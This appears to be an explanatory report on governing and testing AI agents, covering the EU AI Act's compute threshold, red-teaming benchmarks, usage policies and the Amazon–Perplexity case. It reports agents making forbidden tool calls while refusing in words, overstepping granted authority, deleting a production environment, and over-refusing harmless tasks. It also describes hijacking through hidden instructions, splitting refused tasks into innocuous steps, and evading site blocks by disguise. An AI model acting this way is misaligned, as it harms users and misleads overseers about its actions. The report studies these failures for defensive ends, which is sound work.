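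Parts of an agent's work do have right answers. A tester can check whether the agent read the customer's income correctly, stayed within its spending limit and asked for approval when it should have. OpenAI reported similar measures for Operator. The accuracy requirement can therefore apply to some of what agents do, but an average can hide the most serious failures. An agent that takes 10,000 steps and gets one wrong is 99.99% accurate, even if the wrong step deleted every customer account. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) cites a similar failure outside retail, in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and triggered a 13-hour outage.

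Robustness is a better fit because it concerns whether a system holds up when conditions change. But Article 15 mostly treats it as resistance to technical faults, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. Gardhouse and colleagues mention pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that colluded, raising margins at consumers' expense. That harm came from how the algorithms interacted, and a backup for a broken component would not have prevented it. Article 9 helps somewhat because it requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, but it covers only risks they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

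Technical standards could make the accuracy requirement workable by defining what "appropriate" means for open-ended tasks, as Gardhouse and Oueslati recommend. The European Parliament found that only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, was available in October 2026. A company building a high-risk agent today has to choose its own measure of accuracy.

### The 10^25 threshold

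General-purpose models have no single purpose to declare, so lawmakers chose a different trigger for the most powerful ones, the amount of computation used in training (training compute). This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It classifies models with such capabilities as carrying systemic risk, and their providers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

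The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for classifying a model as general-purpose, provided it can also generate language, or produce images or video from text. The threshold is only indicative. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP mainly have to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

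For large language models of a common type, the dense transformer, the guidelines give a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in training. The Commission writes P instead of N. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N, which brings the total to about 6N per token.

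Take a model with 10^11 parameters, trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens:

C ≈ 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate is 10% below the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. But the European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. The developer must also count any later training it does, because the Commission treats that training as part of the same model's lifecycle. Training on a further 1.7 × 10^12 tokens would put this model above the threshold.

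### What counts as training

Under the guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The exceptions matter a good deal for models close to the threshold.

| Activity | Compute for the example model | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Train on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes |
| Generate 10^12 tokens of private training data | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | Yes |
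| Generate the same data and make it public | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | No |
| Evaluate and red-team the model | Varies | No |
| Run the model as agents for 10^12 tokens | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | No |
| Add tools, memory and permissions | No training compute | Nothing to count |

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. If the data is private, the developer has to count the compute used to generate all of it, including any it discards. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Public synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public material.

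The guidelines' annex on compute does not mention reinforcement learning, an important way to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt and has its parameters adjusted to score better. Recital 97 of the Act, quoted in a European Commission (2025) consultation paper, lists reinforcement learning among the usual training methods. Compute that directly updates the parameters certainly counts as training compute. Compute used to generate the attempts should count too, since they resemble private synthetic data and contribute to the model's capabilities. Compute used to train a separate reward model, which can do the scoring, does not count.

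On this reading, the developer in the example could train its model on 10^12 tokens of its own attempts. Generating them takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and training on them takes another 6 × 10^23. The total rises to 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, still just under the threshold, although the model may have become a much better agent.

Distillation opens a wider gap. A developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger one, and the guidelines do not count the larger model's training compute toward the student's total. Suppose the example model, which took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, privately generates 10^13 tokens for a student with 10^10 parameters. Generating the text takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP and training the student takes 6 × 10^23, so the student's total is about a quarter of the threshold, even though it may gain a good part of the larger model's ability. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations*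 (2025) lists distillation, reinforcement learning and greater efficiency as developments that undermine the threshold.

### Computation at run time

When someone uses a trained model, it only has to process tokens, at about 2N operations each. Suppose 100,000 copies of the example model work as refund agents and each processes 10 million tokens. Together they process 10^12 tokens:

2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

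That is about 2% of the training compute, and it does not count towards the threshold. If the developer had used the same amount of compute to generate private training data, all of it would have counted. The agents would have to process 4.5 × 10^13 tokens, three times as many as the model was trained on, to use as much compute as the training did.

The omission matters because a model's abilities aren't fixed once training ends. A model can use extra computation to reason for longer, or to make several attempts and select the best. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that, with total computation held equal, a smaller model that used more of it at run time could outperform one 14 times larger on problems where the smaller model already had some success. In December 2024, the organisation ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of a set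 of visual puzzles in an efficient setting, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. These results show that training compute cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do. However, they come from problems with definite answers, so they don't prove that a refund agent would treat customers better if it reasoned for longer.

Run-time computation can also be used to run more copies of an agent. If each agent handles 100 refunds a day and makes a serious mistake in one of every 10,000, a single agent will make one about every 100 days, and a thousand agents will make about ten a day. The total rises even though no agent has become more capable and the developer has not trained anything new.

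Training compute is still a somewhat useful guide. Extra reasoning helps most when a model has been trained to use it, and that training generally counts toward the threshold. The models that perform best with a lot of run-time computation also tend to come from developers with very large training budgets. The threshold is therefore better for identifying the developers that regulators should watch than for measuring the risk from a particular agent.

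### What the Commission can adjust, and its guidance on agents

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate the figure before the model exists. Large training runs need planning, and the European Commission expects providers to estimate a run's compute before starting it. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Capability tests require an existing model, and no developer can know in advance how many agents its customers will run. The Commission accepts that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" and says it will keep looking for other criteria.

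A provider above the threshold can contest the classification by showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission strongly advises the provider to include details such as expected tool use in its evidence. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because it regards safeguards as a way to manage the risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an undated page of guidance, notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designation. This is the most direct way for an agent's abilities to trigger duties for the developer of its model. The criteria also include a model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 business users in the EU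 have access. That figure captures some of the effect of wide use, but it counts businesses, so a company running a thousand agents is counted once.

The threshold can also change. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described 10^25 as an initial figure, and the Act lets the Commission amend it or add benchmarks. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 2026, still has the original figure. It isn't obvious whether the Commission should raise or lower it. A higher figure would spare models no longer close to the frontier, while a lower one would catch more small models that perform well because of distillation or reinforcement learning.

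The broad definition of an AI system has needed no such adjustment. In its guidance on agents, the European Commission concludes that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover agents. The definition of an AI system meets most of the test for a robust design, because it predates the wide use of agents and applies to them without amendment. It is too early to say that it meets the rest, because neither this guidance nor the draft on high-risk systems is a decision about a particular agent.

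The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids for technical help with evaluating agents' safety and security. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the Commission to explain how far model developers must anticipate the agents that others will build, and who should address harm that arises only when agents interact. Hacker and Holweg's *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* argues that oversight should shift towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and their tools.

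The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives developers of models above the threshold more detailed guidance and a recognised way to comply. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Code requires developers to evaluate their models with tools and scaffolding and to consider whether the models might collude with other AI systems. The developer of the example model, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, would have no such duty under the Act unless the Commission designated the model, even if 100,000 copies of it were paying refunds.

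## Red-teaming and safety tests: from harmful text to harmful actions

Anyone who tests an AI system has to decide in advance what would count as a failure. For chatbots, testers mostly counted a harmful reply to a harmful request as a failure. But an agent can cause harm without writing anything objectionable, so a test that checks only its replies can miss the harm.

### Failures in each form

The table shows what a tester would need for each version of the shop's refund system.

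| Form | What the tester supplies | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Past requests with known outcomes | A wrong label |
| Chatbot | A harmful request, such as how to forge a receipt | A reply that helps |
| Agent | A task, a simulated shop and working tools | An action, or a series of actions, that does harm |
| Multi-agent system | Several agents with different goals | Harm that arises only from their dealings with one another |

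The first two tests take little work because each needs only one input and one output. To test an agent, the tester has to build fake orders, customers and payments, and record every tool call as well as the final message.

Failures between agents are the hardest to set up in a test. Suppose a supplier's agent warns a shop's agent that a batch of shoes may be defective, and the shop's agent refunds everyone who bought a pair. The supplier's agent then takes the refunds as proof of the defect and warns other shops. Each agent responded sensibly to the information it had, so a test of either one alone would probably find no fault.

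### Refusal training and the refusal rate

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers gather such requests, and people write suitable replies or choose the better of two replies from the model. Developers then adjust the model's parameters to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. After this training, a chatbot should decline to explain how to forge a receipt but still answer an ordinary question about returns.

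Researchers usually check the result by measuring the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, explain that this suits chatbots because the harm is in the text, so withholding the text prevents the harm. The measure is also convenient, because researchers can give every model the same list of requests and have another model grade the replies. They usually count refusals of harmless requests too, since a chatbot that declined everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

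*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites a survey of 210 safety benchmarks, the overwhelming majority of which score text. The survey found none that scored a model's refusals and its tool calls together. A refusal rate from a text benchmark is useful for assessing an agent only if a model that declines to describe a harmful act also declines to carry it out.

### The same request as chat and as tool use

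Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavior Beyond Text* with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each request in three versions: as plain chat, with tools available, and with both tools and pressure to comply. The tools included ones for wiring money and changing a student's grade. A program checked every tool call for forbidden actions, such as going ahead without a required approval.

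The five models, which anyone can download, refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests in chat. With tools available, they made forbidden calls for 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused in chat, and under pressure the highest figure rose to 66%. Qwen3-14B had the worst result. It refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, then made a forbidden call for about 150 of those 289. Llama-3.1-70B refused almost the same share in chat, so a buyer comparing chat scores would have thought the two models about equally safe, but it made forbidden calls for only 23% of the requests it had refused.

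Command R has the lowest figure, 10%, but it used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Its score is low mostly because it rarely uses tools, which would make it a poor refund agent.

Gupta and colleagues changed the wording of the requests when they added tools, so their results cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the tools. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) kept each request the same and changed only the instructions around it, in stages. They took the requests from AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks for agents, and tested eight downloadable models. The table gives refusal rates for four of them.

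| Model | Chat | Encouraged to use tools, but has none | Tools visible, told to reply in words | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 98% | 89% | 79% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |

Across all eight models, refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points between chat and action. Mentioning tools made little difference by itself. The drop began once the models were shown real tools, even though they were still instructed to answer in words. The scoring method also changes at that point, from a grading model that reads the reply to a check for harmful tool calls. The columns are therefore not quite comparable, but the change in scoring is unlikely to explain a fall from 94% to 10%.

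Rodríguez and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity and found that it still registered requests as harmful when tools were present. But a request had to register as considerably more harmful than it did without tools before the models refused it. This suggests that the training taught the models to recognise harm, but that recognising it does not reliably lead them to decline to act.

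### Larger and newer models

Cartagena and Teixeira ran a similar comparison in February 2026 on six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They looked for runs where a model refused in its final message but had already made the forbidden tool call. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times. In 211 of those runs (79%), it had also attempted the forbidden action, which a grader who read only the final message would have missed.

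With neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the other five models in 21% to 33%. Much of Claude's lead came from using no tools, which it did in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Adding a paragraph of safety instructions improved all six models' scores and raised GPT-5.2's from 31% to 73%. An agent's safety therefore depends partly on the instructions the shop writes, which a test of the model alone does not cover.

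The newest models do much better. *SEAM* (November 2026) measured how often agents that operate a computer took a harmful action, and also tested them on harmless versions of the same tasks. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol took the harmful action in 0% to 3.6% of runs, compared with 17.5% to 91.6% for the other models. At high effort, however, GPT-6.1-sol ran out of steps in 93% of the harmful tasks, so it rarely got far enough to do harm. Claude Opus 5.5 never took the harmful action, but it also stopped before finishing about 21% of the harmless tasks. GPT-6.1-sol at low effort had the best balance, finishing 84% of the harmless tasks and taking the harmful action in 3.6% of the harmful ones.

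### Whole tasks on the web

Most of these experiments test for a forbidden call. *SAFEARENA* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whole tasks on working copies of four kinds of website, including a forum and an online shop. It pairs each of 250 harmful tasks, such as posting misinformation, with a safe task that needs similar skills.

The five models tested are now old. Refusal rates ranged from 0.7% for Qwen-2-VL-72B to 64% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tasks had no chat version, so the results show how readily the agents complied but not how much less they refused than the same models would in chat. The safe version of each harmful task helps to distinguish caution from incompetence. Llama-3.2-90B completed few harmful tasks, but it struggled with the safe ones too. GPT-4o completed 22.8% of the harmful tasks and 34.4% of the safe ones when a program checked the results. The paper's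 abstract gives 34.7% for the harmful tasks, apparently because a model graded the results for that figure.

Human reviewers of Claude's runs on 150 of the harmful tasks found that it refused 19% immediately and another 45% only after starting work. A refusal rate combines the two. That makes sense for a chatbot, but an agent that refuses at the fifth step has already taken four steps, which may include making a payment.

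Tur and colleagues also took 49 tasks that Claude had refused and had a person resubmit each one as a series of harmless-looking steps. Claude completed all 49. A test that judged one request at a time would not have flagged any of the steps.

### Whether refusal is the right thing to measure

Li and Zhao go further and argue that refusal is the wrong goal for agents. Whether an action is harmful often depends on what the user has authorised, and the action itself does not contain that information. A command to refund $100 is fine if the shop allows refunds of up to $100, and wrong if the cap is $50. They write the condition for a permissible action a as:

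auth(a) ⊆ A

Here auth(a) is the authority the action uses, and A is the authority the user granted. A refusal rate measures neither, so two agents that complete a harmless task get the same score even if one opened a single folder and the other used its access to the whole account.

Li and Zhao draw their evidence from three earlier studies. In one, models trained to resist hijacking failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. In another, which involved no attacker, agents kept to the authority they needed in fewer than 15% of requests. Li and Zhao conclude that training cannot make actions safe, and that software outside the model should enforce least privilege by granting only the permissions a task requires.

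The claim that a model cannot judge actions is too strong. A shop can state its refund cap in the agent's instructions, and the model can then take it into account. Changes to the scaffold can also restore refusal. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused no harmful agent tasks at first, but refused over 90% once they had an explicit safety check and the option to refuse. They still completed at least 93% of harmless tasks. The starting figure of zero exaggerates the improvement, because the models had no refusal mechanism before, but the result is still evidence against the claim. Li and Zhao's criticism of the measure is more convincing, since even a perfect refusal rate would not reveal that an agent had issued a $100 refund when the cap was $50.

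### Agent hijacking

In agent hijacking, the harmful instruction is hidden in data, so the user's own request gives the agent nothing to refuse.

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It describes early tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated settings such as an office and a bank. The strongest attack already known succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the best succeeded in 81% of cases, on tasks that the team had not used to develop it. The 11% figure was accurate for known attacks but was a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

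CAISI also showed that an average success rate can hide differences in severity. The average across five malicious tasks was 57%, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, which would matter far more to a shop.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a larger test, a public competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan. Over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and they hijacked every model at least once. With an average of roughly 19,000 attempts per model, a single success shows only that a model is not immune. The differences between models are more useful to a buyer. Some models were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable ones were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models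 also tended to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true.

### Why the number of steps matters

A chatbot test gives the chance of failure for one reply. An agent has many opportunities to fail in a single task. If the chance of failure at each step is p, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n steps is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the refund agent fails at 0.5% of steps, which would be a good score for a chatbot. Over 200 steps:

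1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63

The agent would fail at least once in about 63% of 200-step tasks, compared with about 22% of 50-step tasks and about 5% of 10-step tasks. To bring the risk for 200 steps down to 1%, the shop would need a failure rate of about one step in 20,000. A tester would have to watch about 60,000 steps without a failure to be 95% confident of that rate.

But the steps are often not independent, which can change the answer a great deal. For example, 1,000 failures across 1,000 tasks of 200 steps each is again a failure rate of 0.5% of steps. If the failures are independent, they affect about 630 tasks. If they come in groups of ten because one mistake leads to nine more, they affect at most 100 tasks, but each of those goes much more badly wrong.

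There is some evidence that failures cluster. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) examined 216 runs of long computer tasks by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that the agents tended to overstep their bounds when they met an obstacle. In about a third of tasks, they bypassed the interface that a user would see. A refund agent that cannot open a customer's photograph might likewise try several improper workarounds in a row. Li and Zhao describe a different chain, in which an agent wrongly refuses a harmless step, the scaffold retries it, and the cycle repeats until time runs out.

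When CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of working, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The rate was probably lower because some of the malicious tasks were much harder than others, and repetition helps little with a task that nearly always fails.

The risk can also grow during a task. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models that handle images refused harmful requests less often when they used tools, partly because the original request became less prominent as tool results accumulated. Repeating the request just before the final response partly reversed this. If the same happens in other agents, a failure rate measured over the first ten steps would underestimate the rate over the next 190. But agents also sometimes notice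 and correct their own mistakes, which the formula ignores. The 63% figure is therefore best used as a warning against extrapolating from short tests. Running complete tasks of realistic length would give a better estimate.

### Why single-turn tests persist

Researchers have known for some time that short tests miss problems, but many still use them. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts for red-teaming. Nineteen worked with single prompts and replies. Only three described tests with several turns, and two of those had previously researched dialogue or hate speech.

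The interviews suggest how the habit persists. Ten of the 22 interviewees reused existing collections, in some cases because few others were available. One chose a collection that earlier papers had used so that the results could be compared fairly. Reuse is sensible for each researcher, but it means that new studies often keep the format and definition of harm used in older ones. Long conversations are also harder to grade, and several interviewees already relied on automatic graders because they had too many replies for people to read.

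The study is weaker evidence about agents than it first appears. The interviewees used "multi-turn" to mean longer conversations, which need not involve tools. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also excluded work on security exploits and code, where tests of agents are probably more common. Fifteen of the interviewees were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the interviews provide little evidence about what large AI companies do internally.

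A defender of red-teaming could fairly reply that these are problems with fixed lists of prompts. Red-teamers can change their methods as soon as a system gains a new tool, without waiting for a new benchmark. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% came from this kind of adaptation, and the competition applied it to 13 models at once. New tests can also be inexpensive. Cartagena and Teixeira collected their data in two days and spent about $120 on access to the models.

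Some developers have adapted as well. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the developers of a family of open models, reports results for words and actions separately. Their main model fully refused 84.3% of direct harmful requests but was less safe when the harm took the form of concrete actions. When a harmful task escalated over several rounds, it and the three comparison models each refused no more than half the time.

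Red-teaming has therefore remained more useful than the refusal rate as the concern has shifted from harmful text to harmful actions. But its results are harder to compare, because they depend on the testers' skill and how long they keep trying. If a model does better than last year's, it may be safer, or the testers may have been less inventive. Fixed tests remain useful for tracking changes over time if they score actions and someone keeps adding new attacks.

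### Tests with several agents

Red-teaming of multi-agent systems was still at an early stage in mid-2026. Most adversarial tests assume that the attacker is a person. But the refund agent may also have to deal with a supplier's agent that is dishonest, mistaken or following different instructions. Developers do not yet train models to deal with agents whose interests conflict with those of the models' users.

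AI agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. A self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among people could still be dangerous among other self-driving cars, which behave differently. These failures often appear unexpectedly and are hard to reproduce in a lab, so researchers expect to need simulations and field trials as well as deliberate attacks. Microsoft has tested large numbers of interacting agents and found risks that arise only in networks, such as agents amplifying false information as they pass it on.

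The shop could simulate its suppliers' agents, but the simulation would reflect the shop's guesses about how they behave. A realistic test would need the suppliers' cooperation, and companies are reluctant to open their agents to one another because of commercial secrecy. Even if the suppliers agreed, the result would hold only until one of them changed its agent's model or instructions.

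## Usage policies and website rules written for people and crawlers

A tester can show that a refund agent will do something harmful, but someone still has to forbid it. AI companies do this mainly through usage policies, and websites have their own rules about which programs may visit. Companies wrote the first usage policies for people who type requests. Website owners wrote their rules for human visitors and for crawlers, which are programs that copy pages in bulk, but an agent that shops for someone is neither.

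### How a usage policy works

A customer accepts the usage policy when opening an account. The company then looks for violations, mostly with automatic filters that scan requests and replies. It can block a request, warn the customer or close the account. If someone asks a chatbot to forge a receipt, the request is good evidence of their intent, and the company knows whose account to close.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has three parts. The first bans certain uses for everyone. The second sets extra requirements for uses that are more likely to harm individuals, and the third gives guidelines for particular cases, including chatbots, products for minors and agents.

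Suppose a manager tells a company's AI refund agent to "handle returns," and the agent later searches a customer's social media for signs of dishonesty. A filter that checks requests would miss this because the manager's request was proper. The company could also scan the agent's tool calls, but each may look harmless, as the steps did when Tur and colleagues split up tasks that Claude had refused.

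### What the revisions added

| Date | Company | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI | Developers no longer register their applications; OpenAI monitors use instead |
| February 2023 | OpenAI | One policy replaces separate rules on content and on types of application |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Clearer wording |
| January 2025 | OpenAI | Clearer prohibitions under existing laws |
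| September 2025 | Anthropic | New material on cybersecurity and agents |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | One set of rules for all products |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Clearer rules on high-stakes uses and minors; approval for national security and law enforcement uses |

The first two entries come from the changelog OpenAI published in 2023. The November 2022 change removed registration, which would be useful now because a shop might have to tell OpenAI that its chatbot could now pay refunds.

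The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) has two entries for that year, and neither mentions agents, although the January entry came six days after OpenAI released Operator. OpenAI covered agents in a separate document, *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), which explains how the existing rules apply to the agent. For example, nobody may use it to defraud or spam people. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* now also lists a policy for business agents.

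OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy bans customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including housing, employment, and "financial activities and credit". This is the policy's most important rule for agents, although it doesn't use the word "agent". It clearly covers an agent that decides who may pay in instalments, but it is less clear whether a $60 refund counts as a financial activity. Unlike the European Commission's draft test for high-risk systems, OpenAI's rule depends on whether a person reviews the decision, so a shop could break it just by removing its reviewer.

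In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* announced a revision to the policy under the heading "Addressing cybersecurity and agentic use". Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* links the revision to two Anthropic products, the coding agent Claude Code and a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. Anthropic's support article *Using agents according to our Usage Policy* gives examples of banned uses, such as tracking people online without their consent or compiling profiles of their personal circumstances.

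These examples are useful, but they mostly describe old kinds of misuse that agents make easier. A person with a spreadsheet could also compile such profiles. The article lists what customers must not use agents to do, but it doesn't address cases where the agent chooses a forbidden method for a permitted task.

Anthropic's later wording comes closer to addressing this problem. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* summarizes the version that took effect on 12 November 2026. It says that when a model makes recommendations in areas such as credit, employment and physical action, customers must have a qualified person review them, disclose that AI is involved, and use independent safety controls. Such controls can stop an agent whatever its user intended. OpenAI's revision took effect eight days later, and its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) also lists clearer requirements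 for high-stakes uses.

### Who the user is

Under OpenAI's guidance for ChatGPT agent, the user is a person at least 18 years old who has agreed to the company's terms. Anthropic's policy is broader and, according to ConductAtlas' summary, covers everyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, including people who use Claude through another company's software.

Suppose the shop's agent runs on Claude and works through 300 returns overnight, after the manager gives it one instruction and goes home. During the night, customers write to the agent, and it asks a supplier's agent to confirm that a batch of shoes was defective. The manager is plainly a user, and so are the customers on the wider definition. The supplier's agent also submits inputs when it replies, but it cannot accept terms, and the people who run it may never have seen Anthropic's policy.

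Anthropic can still hold the shop to the policy, because the shop has the account. This works for deciding whom to ban, but it helps less with detecting violations, since the instruction from six o'clock shows little about what the agent was doing eight hours later. A ban would also stop every honest refund, and it would not affect a supplier's agent that caused the trouble and runs on another company's model.

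### Robots.txt and visitors that are not crawlers

Since 1994, website owners have been able to use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. The file addresses each crawler by its user-agent string, a label that a program sends with every request to identify itself. Two lines are enough to ask a named crawler to avoid the whole site. Compliance is voluntary, and a program's operator can set the label to anything.

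The robots.txt convention suits search engines, which visit the same sites repeatedly and want good relations with their owners. An agent that compares the price of one pair of shoes at ten shops opens about as many pages as the shopper would, so the usual complaints about crawlers, that they burden servers and copy content wholesale, apply less to it. Perplexity, an AI search company, has argued that its assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch a page for someone, and so need not follow robots.txt.

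Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that Amazon had already blocked the crawler that gathers training data for ChatGPT, and then added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", which fetches live pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question. Amazon could write a separate rule only because OpenAI gives the two programs different names.

Many agents offer no such handle. Staufer and colleagues recorded what the makers of their 30 agents publish about conduct on the web:

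- Six state explicitly that their crawlers respect robots.txt.
- Sixteen give no clear statement about robots.txt, about the puzzles that sites use to keep out bots, or about how they reach websites.
- Twenty-one have no documented default of disclosing to users or third parties that they are AI.
- Seven publish stable user-agent strings and network addresses that a site can check.
- Six use labels resembling those of the Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses, so their traffic resembles a person's.

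The other 24 in the first figure do not necessarily ignore robots.txt; the researchers just found no statement that they follow it. The figure may also overstate compliance among the six, because a company can keep its crawler within the rules but exempt the agent that acts for a user, a distinction Perplexity draws.

*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, a report by the web traffic company Cloudflare, describes a test in which Perplexity used undeclared crawlers to get around blocks. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User stopped after reading the ban in the robots.txt file. It also stopped when Cloudflare removed the ban and showed it a block page instead. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots, so it has an interest in the problem, but the contrast suggests that compliance is technically easy.

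### Amazon and Perplexity

The best-known dispute over these rules concerns Comet, Perplexity's browser. Its Assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account, search for products and buy them. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, explains that a browser agent uses the same links and buttons as a person, so it works on a site whether or not the owner wants it there.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter of 31 October 2025, Kaba (2025) wrote on Amazon's behalf that the company's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves, and that Perplexity's Comet presented itself as Google Chrome. Amazon blocked Comet in August 2025 and says that Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that evaded the block. Amazon argues that a store must be able to recognise agents to protect customers' data, and cites reports that attackers could hijack Comet. It also complains that Comet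 may miss the best price or fail to offer a combined delivery.

Perplexity replied that customers should be free to choose their own assistants, and in a post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025) it called Amazon's conduct "litigious bullying". According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity also argued that an agent inherits its user's permissions. Amazon's critics note that it has its own shopping assistant and could use its rules to keep out rivals.

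Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stay off Amazon's store. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order before it took effect.

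On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The federal law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the customer had accessed Amazon and that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that this depended on how the Assistant works. It takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click, so only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak.

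This reasoning could, oddly, give ChatGPT agent, which identifies itself, less protection than Comet, which did not. ChatGPT agent runs on a computer that OpenAI hosts, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, so its requests to a website come from OpenAI's servers. The Ninth Circuit left open whether a company is liable when its own servers contact the site.

The ruling was narrow in other ways. It gave a preliminary view of two anti-hacking laws, and a footnote preserves Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), law professor Eric Goldman quotes the footnote and warns that if websites rely on contracts instead of those laws, ordinary people may have to check every site's terms before sending an agent there.

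Amazon has since moved in that direction. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused its request to restore the ban on Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) writes that the complaint relies on contract law, as did Amazon's block on Meta's assistant Muse a day earlier. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions the customers had accepted.

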